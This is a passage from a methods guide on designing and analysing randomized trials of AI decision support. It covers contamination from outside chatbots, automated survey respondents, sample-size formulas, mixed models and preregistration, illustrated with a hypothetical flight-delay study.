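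If a problem shows up only after assignment, researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis and report a second analysis with the exclusions. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, did this in an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, who answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Dropping 25 very poor answers barely changed the results. They also checked whether dropout differed between groups, and found that 64% of those offered an AI assistant finished, compared with 66% of the others.

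### When the unaided arm has an AI

Control contamination occurs when participants in the unaided arm use their own AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists it as a threat to any claim that the study's AI caused a difference between the arms.

Suppose the study's AI raises accuracy by 10 points, and 30% of the unaided arm uses another AI that helps just as much. Those people raise the unaided arm's average by 0.30 × 10 = 3 points, so the measured effect is 7 points. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so the researchers need (10/7)² = 2.04 times as many people. Doubling the sample restores the chance of detecting an effect, but the estimate will still be 7 points instead of 10.

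An outside AI may also be more helpful than the one in the study. In general,

measured effect = true effect − share using an outside AI × gain from that AI.

The flight study is vulnerable to outside AI use because its flights are real, and participants might be able to use a chatbot with web search to look up whether a particular flight was late. Doing so would raise a participant's accuracy from 60% to nearly 100%. If 15% of the unaided arm did this, the arm's average accuracy would rise by about 6 points, and an effect of 7 points would appear to be only about 1 point.

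Cruces and colleagues measured outside AI use in their experiment. They told everyone not to consult outside sources, recorded when participants left the page, and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the control group, which had no assistant, 6% left clear traces of AI use, such as fragments of a chat. Another 7% left the page and their answers suddenly grew longer, much as answers did among people who used the assistant. With about 13% of the control group suspected of using AI, and 84% of those offered the assistant using it, the two groups differed in AI use by 71 percentage points instead of 84. If the outside AIs helped as much as the assistant, the experiment captured about 85% of the effect it would have found if nobody in the control group had used AI.

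Participants in the unaided arm sometimes use AI without meaning to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, and that in longer studies people may turn to commercial AI tools after hours. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind. They classify defining the control group and keeping the arms separate as familiar problems for which the usual remedies are no longer enough.

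Researchers can control outside AI use more tightly when they run the browser themselves. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students in the group without AI could use Google, but the researchers had switched off its AI features and blocked the main chatbot sites. The researchers acknowledged that this differs from how students normally search. On a crowdsourcing platform, people use their own computers, so researchers can't block anything outside the study's page.

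### How often participants use an outside AI

Published estimates of outside AI use range from 0% to 35%, and most depend on what participants admit or what software flags. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed it more directly. They studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. They matched the chat times to records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, then used a language model to assess whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

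Workers had used ChatGPT in 7,100 submissions, or 1%. Although 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once, 5% of them (21 people) made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%. The overall rate did not rise detectably over more than three years.

Weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from it than Prolific workers in general, which biases the 1% estimate upward. But 76.5% of them also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see those chats, which biases it downward. The workers had also agreed to share their records, which people who cheat often may be less willing to do.

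Xu and Malkin found much higher rates, 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They flagged people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using AI. With about 50 people per platform, 8% is four people, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the percentages are rough.

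### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 68% of workers had ever used ChatGPT, but they used it in 1% of submissions. Someone planning an experiment needs to know the share of submissions involving AI, measured on a task like their own.

Outside AI use varies greatly with the task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly one third. Veselovsky and colleagues, cited by Xu and Malkin, estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when summarising text. People may resent having to write paragraphs, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. Rating a picture or reporting a mood takes less effort than asking a chatbot.

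ChatGPT use in studies of decision quality could therefore be much higher than the 1% average. About 52% of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, reading or reasoning. If such tasks made up only a tenth of all submissions, ChatGPT would have helped with about 5% of those tasks.

Participants are probably especially tempted to use a chatbot on factual questions with a bonus, because a chatbot can often answer them and each right answer earns money. A bonus for accuracy therefore encourages people in the unaided arm to get help as well as to think. Under the bonus proposed earlier for the flight study, a participant who is right 60% of the time earns £1.44, while one who looks up every flight earns £2.40. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT in better-paid studies, even after allowing for how long the studies took. Better-paid studies may also be harder,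 so this doesn't prove that money was the reason.

The risk of losing payment is a weak deterrent. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. In 60 cases, the instructions visible in the chat clearly prohibited AI, and all of those workers got paid.

Rare use still biases results a little. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the formula above predicts when the outside AI is as helpful as the study's. They also cite a projection in which AI use inflated a result. In a study of AI assistance, the main risk is underestimating the benefit, because outside AI makes the unaided arm more like the assisted one. If the outside AI gives bad answers, the study overestimates the benefit instead.

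### Fully automated respondents

A program can also take the whole survey without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that gave itself an age, education and income, and used its earlier answers to keep its replies consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

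Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows what a program can do when given a link to a survey, but not that such programs can open accounts on a platform, build up a history there and go unnoticed over many studies. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't test the claim. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply, and two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

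Two surveys of real platforms produced different results. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected automated respondents in 11% to 16% of cases on MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran their own tests on seven platforms, where 6% to 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people they tested in person.

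The two sets of tests may not measure the same thing. Someone who fails an AI test could be a careless human, and people are probably more careful with a researcher present than they are at home. The 2.4% may therefore understate how many people fail online, and some of the 6% to 41% may be human. Researchers have mistaken careless people for bots before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed more than 97% of the responses in its sample to bots, while later papers concluded that most such poor answers come from people.

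The lower estimate comes from a study by Gordon and colleagues that Prolific paid for and that used a detector Prolific built, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a test on surveys already known to be automated or human, the detector correctly classified all 125 automated surveys and all 124 human ones, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. The study also used people with high approval ratings, so its figures may not hold for a sample without that filter.

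Westwood has shown that the checks can fail, but neither survey shows that they usually fail on the better platforms. That could change quickly. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine automated systems take the same survey. Three ran on a powerful but ordinary computer with no usage fees, which weakens the argument that automation costs more than a survey pays. No single check caught all nine, and written answers distinguished them from people better than timing or ratings did.

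In a two-arm experiment, a few automated respondents shrink the measured effect only slightly if they ignore the study's AI and are equally common in both arms, because they score the same with and without it. If they made up 5% of each arm, an effect of 7 points would shrink to 6.65. Careless humans are the larger problem, since Gordon and colleagues found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than automated respondents or AI help.

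### Keeping outside AI out of the unaided arm

Choice of platform affects data quality more than anything else researchers can change without altering the study. Gordon and colleagues found the best data on platforms that recruit and manage their own participants, and the worst on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. As in the earlier comparison of Prolific with MTurk, the better data were worth the higher price. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, says that the company verifies identities and that its check for automated respondents was 100% accurate in internal tests, though this is the company's account of its own product. Platforms could also identify the few workers responsible for most AI use by recording repeated use across studies. Researchers can't do this within a single study because they observe each person only once.

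Private or invented cases stop participants from looking up the answer. The researchers in the flight study could remove flight numbers and dates, or use an airline's unpublished records. A chatbot could still reason about the weather and the hour of departure as well as the study's AI does, so before recruiting anyone, researchers should give current chatbots exactly what participants will see. If a chatbot would raise a participant's accuracy by only 2 points, contamination of 15% would shift the result by 0.3 points, which hardly matters. If the gain were 20 points, the shift would be 3 points, and the researchers should change the cases. With invented cases, someone also has to decide how often each outcome occurs, and participants' knowledge of real flights may then mislead them.

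Clear instructions are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. Xu and Malkin told one group on Prolific that the study needed the opinions of real people and asked them to agree not to use AI. Zero out of 50 people were suspected of using it, compared with four out of 50 without the request, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Argentine experiment, about 13% of the people without the assistant seem to have used AI despite two reminders. The instructions should also tell people in the assisted arm to use only the study's AI, since they can open another one.

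Logging shows when participants paste text or leave the page, and it works best when the task requires writing. In the Argentine experiment, 31% of participants without the assistant left the page, but the researchers suspected fewer than half of those who left of using AI. Among participants who had the assistant, 19% also left. Xu and Malkin found that counting tab changes alone produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. In a task like the flight study, participants only click "late" or "on time", so there is no text to paste, and a log can't record what someone does on another device. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved such fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover. Researchers can add one written question, such as the reason for a single decision, so that the log can record pasting. They should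 also tell participants what the study logs.

Blocking paste altogether can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. It might work better on a platform with more conscientious workers.

Researchers can easily ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, provided that participants know an honest answer won't affect their pay. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 150 people on Prolific reported using AI, although the log flagged five of them. Self-reports are therefore useful evidence only when participants say they used AI.

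An indirect question can protect people who would rather not admit using AI. In a list experiment, everyone reports how many statements on a list are true of them, and a random half see an extra statement about using AI. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates how many people have used it, without revealing who. Sehgal and colleagues used a version of this with 1,996 Prolific workers and estimated that 14% had used AI on a study at some point, compared with 11% when they asked others directly. The margin of error was about 4.5 points. With the 400 people in the flight study, it would be about 10 points, too wide to detect moderate contamination.

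### Reporting results with and without suspects

Researchers have to decide whether to keep the data from participants they flag. Dropping it could skew the sample, because people who seek outside help may differ from those who don't. In the Argentine experiment, the researchers suspected outside help among 15% of the more educated participants without the assistant and 11% of the less educated ones.

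Suppose that 30 of the 200 people in the unaided arm of the flight study use an AI and score 75%, and that the researchers identify all of them. The true effect of the study's AI is 7 points. What the researchers find depends on how well those 30 would have done alone:

| Accuracy of the 30 if they had worked alone | Effect with everyone kept | Effect with the 30 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 points | 5.2 points |
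| 60% | 4.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 6.3 points | 8.8 points |

Dropping participants suspected of using outside AI from the unaided arm gives the right answer only if, working alone, they would have scored the same as everyone else. Dropping weaker participants raises the arm's average score and makes the AI's benefit look too small, while dropping stronger ones makes it look too large. Since nobody knows how the suspected participants would have done alone, the study should report results with and without them, and the number suspected in each arm.

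As with other exclusions, the main analysis should include everyone. Researchers should decide what counts as suspected outside AI use before they see any scores, and apply the same definition to both arms. Otherwise they may be tempted to exclude participants who did surprisingly well without the AI, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. If the conclusion depends on whether suspected users are included, researchers should repeat the study with cases where outside chatbots are of little use.

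## Working out the sample size and analysing the data

Researchers first have to work out how many people they would need if nobody in the unaided arm used outside AI. That number depends on how small an effect they want to detect, how many decisions each person makes, and how much people differ in skill. If some people in the unaided arm do use outside AI, the study can need twice as many people.

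### Why 24 decisions are not 24 observations

In each arm of the flight study, only 200 people make the 4,800 decisions. Someone who judges most of the first 12 flights correctly is probably good at the task and will do well on the next 12 too. Those later answers add less information than 12 answers from new people would.

The within-person correlation, r, is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from lasting differences between people in the same arm. If r is 0, everyone has the same underlying accuracy, and 24 decisions by one person are as informative as one decision each by 24 people. If r is 1, each person is either always right or always wrong, so a second decision adds no information. With an average accuracy of 65%, an r of 0.05 means the standard deviation of people's underlying accuracy is about 11 percentage points.

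In general, m decisions by one person are worth m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. At r = 0.05, 24 decisions are worth about 11, 48 are worth about 14, and no number can be worth more than 20.

A researcher who treated all the flight decisions as independent would report the 7-point effect with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 8.9 points, but the correct interval at r = 0.05 is 4.2 to 9.8. The mistake matters more when the AI has no effect, because the researcher would then find a "significant" difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

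### How many people each arm needs

For two arms of equal size, the usual approximation is

people per arm = 15.7 × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r] / (m × d²),

where p is the average accuracy, m the number of decisions per person, r the within-person correlation and d the smallest effect the study should detect. The formula gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is d, with a 5% two-sided risk of a false positive. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors away from zero, and 15.7 is 2 × 2.8², with the 2 there because both arms contribute chance error.

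Suppose p = 0.65, r = 0.05 and d = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 24 decisions each, the calculation is 15.7 × 0.2275 × 2.15 / (24 × 0.0025) = 128 people per arm. The last column below assumes six minutes of instructions, a minute per flight and pay of £9 an hour, before bonuses and fees:

| Decisions per person | People per arm | Minutes per person | Pay for both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,429 | 7 | £3,001 |
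| 12 | 185 | 18 | £999 |
| 24 | 128 | 30 | £1,152 |
| 48 | 100 | 54 | £1,620 |

Increasing the number of decisions per person from 24 to 48 reduces the sample by 28 people per arm but costs more overall, because the extra decisions add little new information about each person. Twelve decisions per person would be cheapest here, but a study of how people change with repeated use needs a longer series.

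The value of r should come from a pilot. If s is the standard deviation of participants' scores, then

r = [m × s² / (p(1 − p)) − 1] / (m − 1).

With 24 decisions and p = 0.65, a standard deviation of 14.3 points gives r = 0.05. The standard deviation of 10 points used earlier to illustrate Hedges' g implies an r close to zero, which is optimistic for most tasks. If r were 0.10, the study would need 197 people per arm instead of 128.

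The choice of d matters most, because halving it quadruples the sample. Detecting an effect of 2 points takes 800 people per arm when each person makes 24 decisions. It is better to base d on the effect that would change somebody's decision than on the average effect in earlier work, which some researchers use. If an airline would adopt the AI only for a gain of at least 2 points, a study that can detect only gains of 5 points or more may not help it decide. The average gain of 0.53 standard deviations in *AutoAnalysis* is a poor guide to any one study. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the variation between its results reflects real differences rather than chance, and crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

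### Why interactions need far more people

Researchers often want to know whether the AI helps some people more than others. This difference between two effects is called an interaction, and *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows why measuring one takes so many people.

Suppose half of the N participants fly often and half rarely, with both kinds split equally between the arms. If σ is the standard deviation of participants' scores, the average effect compares two groups of N/2 and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction compares four groups of N/4 and has twice the standard error, 4σ/√N. Researchers need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, they need another four times as many, or 16 times in total, for the same power.

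With an average effect of 5 points and 24 decisions each, this gives:

| Effect on frequent flyers | Effect on others | Interaction | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | 128 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 512 |
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | 2,048 |

The figure of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Gelman considers that ratio a reasonable default when an effect is fairly stable across people, but a commenter on his post called it contentious. As the first row shows, if an AI helps only one group, the interaction is as easy to detect as the average effect.

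A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half its size. Interaction estimates that do reach significance are then, on average, more than three times the true size, because an estimate has to be well above the true effect to be significant. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found a median power of 18% for typical interactions across 159 psychology studies.

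Testing for an interaction takes fewer participants when each person completes both kinds of task being compared. To find out whether the AI helps more with morning flights than with evening ones, researchers can give everyone 12 of each. Differences in general skill then cancel out, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 230 people per arm instead of 512, provided that people who are good at one kind of flight are equally good at the other.

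### The number of distinct cases

Everyone in the flight study judges the same 24 flights. More participants give a more precise estimate of the AI's effect on those flights, but an airline cares about flights in general, and a different 24 might have produced a different effect.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, treat the cases as a sample in the same way as the participants. When both arms judge the same cases, the squared standard error of the AI's effect gains an extra term,

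(standard deviation of the AI's effect across cases)² / number of distinct cases.

This term can be large in studies of AI advice. In the earlier breakdown of the flight study, the advice raised accuracy by 14.7 points on the 18 flights where the AI was right and lowered it by 16 points on the other six. The standard deviation across the 24 flights is 13.3 points. If the researchers had drawn those flights at random, the choice of flights would add a standard error of 13.3/√24 = 2.7 points, nearly twice the 1.4 points from the participants. The interval for flights in general would run from about 1 to 13 points instead of 4.2 to 9.8.

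Recruiting more people does not reduce the 2.7 points. If the true average effect were 5 points and varied as much between flights, a study with 24 randomly drawn flights would detect it less than half the time, even with a million participants. Judd and colleagues say this surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will always give enough power. They cite a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 cases, which they call targets.

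Giving different people different cases solves much of the problem without lengthening the task. With the pool of 600 flights suggested earlier, the extra standard error would fall from 2.7 points to about 0.5. When cases are scarce, each group of participants can share a set. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people respond to 15 cases each, and giving every group of ten its own set raises the number of cases in the study from 15 to 45. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did something similar in the card game, where each group of participants had 20 different sets of visible cards and four to six people played each set.

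Researchers can also fix the AI's accuracy and draw cases separately from those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Most of the 13.3 points come from the difference between these two kinds of flight, so fixing their proportions removes most of the extra error. The result then applies only to an AI that is right 75% of the time. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which asked people to spot fraudulent emails with or without an AI. Each participant saw eight emails that the AI classified correctly, from a pool of 24, and two that it got wrong, from a pool of six. With only six misclassified emails, the study provides much weaker evidence about how people handle the AI's mistakes than about how they use its correct answers.

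### Simulating the study before running it

The formula assumes two equal arms and a simple comparison. For anything more complicated, researchers can simulate the experiment:

1. Create artificial participants who differ in skill and cases that differ in difficulty.
2. Give half of the participants the AI's answers, with an assumed effect on their decisions.
3. Analyse the artificial data exactly as planned for the real data.
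4. Repeat this a thousand times for each possible sample size, and count how often the result is significant.

Researchers should also run the simulation with an assumed effect of zero. If far more than 5% of those runs give a significant result, something is wrong with the analysis. Judd and colleagues provide a free web application that calculates power for the common designs in which both participants and cases vary.

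The assumed effect is usually a bigger source of error than the simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, used the estimates to simulate studies with 100 to 500 participants, and chose 300. A pilot of that size is useful for estimating how much people vary, but not for estimating the effect. Suppose the flight study had a pilot with 28 people per arm and the true effect was 5 points. The standard error of the estimated effect would be 3.8 points, so the pilot could easily show an effect of 9. If researchers relied on that estimate, they would recruit only 40 people per arm and have a 35% chance of detecting the true effect.

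Researchers should also simulate an ideal decision-maker, to check that using the information affects the score. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented study in which people see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a car park. Salting costs 10 points if it doesn't freeze, and not salting costs 100 points if it does. The chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, all equally common.

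Someone who ignores the forecast faces an average chance of about 8% and does best by never salting, for an average score of −7.96. An ideal decision-maker who reads the forecast salts on the two riskier kinds of day and averages −5.69. If the study pays a dollar per decision plus a cent per point, ignoring the forecast earns 92.0 cents per decision and using it perfectly earns 94.3. That is only 2.5% more, so participants have little reason to look at the forecast. Researchers can calculate this before they spend anything.

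Hullman and colleagues require studies of how well people use information to have at least enough power to distinguish an ideal decision-maker's score with that information from the score without it. Suppose that an ideal decision-maker would judge 80% of all flights correctly with the AI's answer and 72% from the facts alone, because the answer corrects a wrong judgment on 14% of flights and spoils a right one on 6%. On 24 randomly drawn flights, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so even an ideal decision-maker might score no better with the AI than without it. On 600 flights, the standard error is 1.8 points, small enough to make the gap clear.

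The AI may help real people even if the gap is small. If the AI had no information beyond the facts on the screen, an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from it, but participants who combine those facts badly could gain a lot. The study could then show that the AI makes up for poor reasoning, but it couldn't measure how well people use new information from an AI.

### Comparing the arms

For the main analysis, researchers can simply calculate each participant's score over all 24 flights and compare the average of the 200 scores in one arm with the average of the 200 in the other. Each person then counts as one observation, which accounts for the correlation among that person's responses.

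The analysis keeps everyone in the arm that the computer assigned, including people who ignored the AI or failed a check. Excluding people can bias the comparison, as may have happened in the second experiment by Bogani and colleagues, on identifying birds. They excluded 209 of 551 people, and 130 of the 196 who failed an attention check were in the unaided arm. The checks were hidden in on-screen text, which the researchers suspect people without the AI had less reason to read. If the unaided people who passed were unusually careful, their average was too high and the AI's benefit looked too small. To refill the unaided arm, the researchers stopped assigning people fully at random and placed the last 151 where they needed them. The first 400 people alone gave the same results, which suggests that the change in assignment didn't distort the findings. Testing whether the exclusions did would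 take another analysis that keeps everyone.

Researchers can show how much the missing scores of people who quit could change the result. Suppose that 20 of the 200 people in the unaided arm of the flight study quit, and the rest average 60%. If the people who quit would have scored between 50% (guessing) and 80% (the best attainable), the arm's true average is between 59% and 62%. If the assisted arm averages 67%, the effect is between 5 and 8 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

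### Models with participants and cases

To generalise to new cases as well as new people, researchers can use a mixed model, a regression that gives each participant and each case its own random adjustment. For right and wrong answers, a suitable model is

log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × AI + person + case + (case × AI).

Here "AI" is 1 in the assisted arm and 0 in the unaided arm, and b₁ is the average effect of AI assistance. The "person" term allows for differences in skill, and the "case" term for differences in difficulty. The last term allows the effect of assistance to vary from case to case.

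Leaving out the last term is an easy mistake. The model then accounts for some flights being harder than others but not for the AI being more useful on some than on others, so its interval is too narrow for new flights. Bogani and colleagues adjusted for participants and emails but not for how much the AI helped with each email, so their results are more certain for the 30 emails they used than for emails in general. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez adjusted for each participant but not for the piles. Judd and colleagues also warn against analysing shared cases as if each participant had a separate set, because this ignores differences between cases and can produce many false positives.

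The model's output is in log-odds, which few readers can interpret, so researchers should convert the effect back to percentage points. The flight study's rise from 60% to 67% is an odds ratio of about 1.35, which sounds like a much larger gain than 7 points.

### Several outcomes and several subgroups

A study might measure accuracy, payoff, time, confidence and trust. If the AI affected none of them and the five were unrelated, there would be a 23% chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the 5% level. The best protection is to name one main outcome in advance, usually the payoff under the scoring rule given to participants, and to present the others as supporting evidence.

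If several outcomes matter equally, researchers can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With three tests, each result must have p < 0.017 to count as significant, and the flight study would need 171 people per arm instead of 128. Bogani and colleagues corrected for all six comparisons between their four groups. Accuracy on the emails was 76% without the AI and 81% with its answers alone, a difference that was still significant after the correction (p = 0.043).

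Another mistake is to conclude that the AI helps only one subgroup because its effect is significant there and not elsewhere. Suppose a study with 128 people per arm finds that the AI helps frequent flyers by 7 points and others by 3, with a standard error of about 2.5 points in each subgroup. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 3.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the likely explanations for why so many studies with small samples report interactions. Researchers should test the difference itself and report how many subgroups they examined.

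### Reporting a result close to zero

"No significant difference" can mean that the AI has no effect worth caring about or that the study was too small to find one. The interval shows which. Suppose two studies with 24 decisions per person both estimate a gain of 0.5 points, and an effect smaller than 2 points in either direction would make no practical difference:

| People per arm | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
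|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.0 to 4.0 points | −2.4 to 3.4 points | A useful gain or a real loss is still possible |
| 800 | −0.9 to 1.9 points | −0.7 to 1.7 points | Any effect is probably too small to matter |

Researchers can use an equivalence test to decide formally whether the effect lies within set limits, here −2 and +2 points. They test whether the effect is above −2 and whether it is below +2, each with a 5% error rate, and claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. They must choose the limits before seeing the data, since almost any result counts as equivalent if the limits are wide enough. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 870 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points.

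Researchers who can't recruit such a sample can at least state how large an effect their study could have detected. *Bloom* (2025), on using a language model to help people change their behaviour, had 54 participants in two conditions. It reports differences between the conditions of about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction and states that the study lacked the power to detect effects of that size. With 27 people per group, a simple comparison would have had 80% power only for differences of more than three quarters of a standard deviation.

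Gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice can cancel out, so reports should also give the effect of each kind of advice separately, whatever the overall result.

### What to fix in advance

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. It lets readers see which analyses the researchers chose before they knew the results. For the flight study, the plan should fix:

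- the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, such as the average effect of having the AI on all 24 flights, and whether the claim covers only those flights or flights in general
- the main outcome and the scoring rule
- the smallest effect of interest and the limits for equivalence
- the sample size and the rule for stopping recruitment
- the rules for exclusions, dropouts and technical failures
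- the statistical model, including its random terms
- the few subgroups and secondary outcomes that the researchers will test.

Researchers who test the result after each fifth of the sample and stop as soon as it is significant raise their chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. Bogani and colleagues recruited in batches but avoided this problem because they checked only the number of eligible people after each batch and did not analyse the outcomes.

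Researchers can still change their analysis after they have planned it. After the email experiment, Bogani and colleagues discovered that they had shown incorrect information from the AI with one of the emails. They dropped the 91 decisions about that email, out of 3,630, and reported that keeping them made no difference. Readers can judge this change because the researchers explained it and gave both results.

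### What to publish

A reader should be able to work out what participants knew and what they were trying to achieve, but this is often impossible. Of the 39 studies of decisions with AI that Hullman and colleagues checked, six gave too little detail to tell whether the researchers had judged participants by the rule that determined their rewards. Seven left it unclear whether better answers earned more.

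The report or its supplement should contain the full instructions for each arm, the scoring rule as participants read it, every case with its true answer, and every answer and confidence value the AI showed. For a live chatbot, it should also include the hidden instructions, the model version and the conversations, with personal details removed. It should give the number of people assigned, excluded and analysed in each arm, with the reasons for exclusions, and one row of data for each decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez published their data and code along with a playable version of their card game, which conveys the task better than a description does.

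Later syntheses also need the number of participants and the standard deviation in each condition. Vaccaro and colleagues could include an experiment in *AutoAnalysis* only if it reported these numbers or enough information to calculate them. The report should specify which standard deviation it means. In the flight study, the 7-point gain is about 0.5 standard deviations of participants' scores but only 0.15 standard deviations of single decisions, so a synthesis that mixed the two could make the same AI look three times as helpful in one study as in another.
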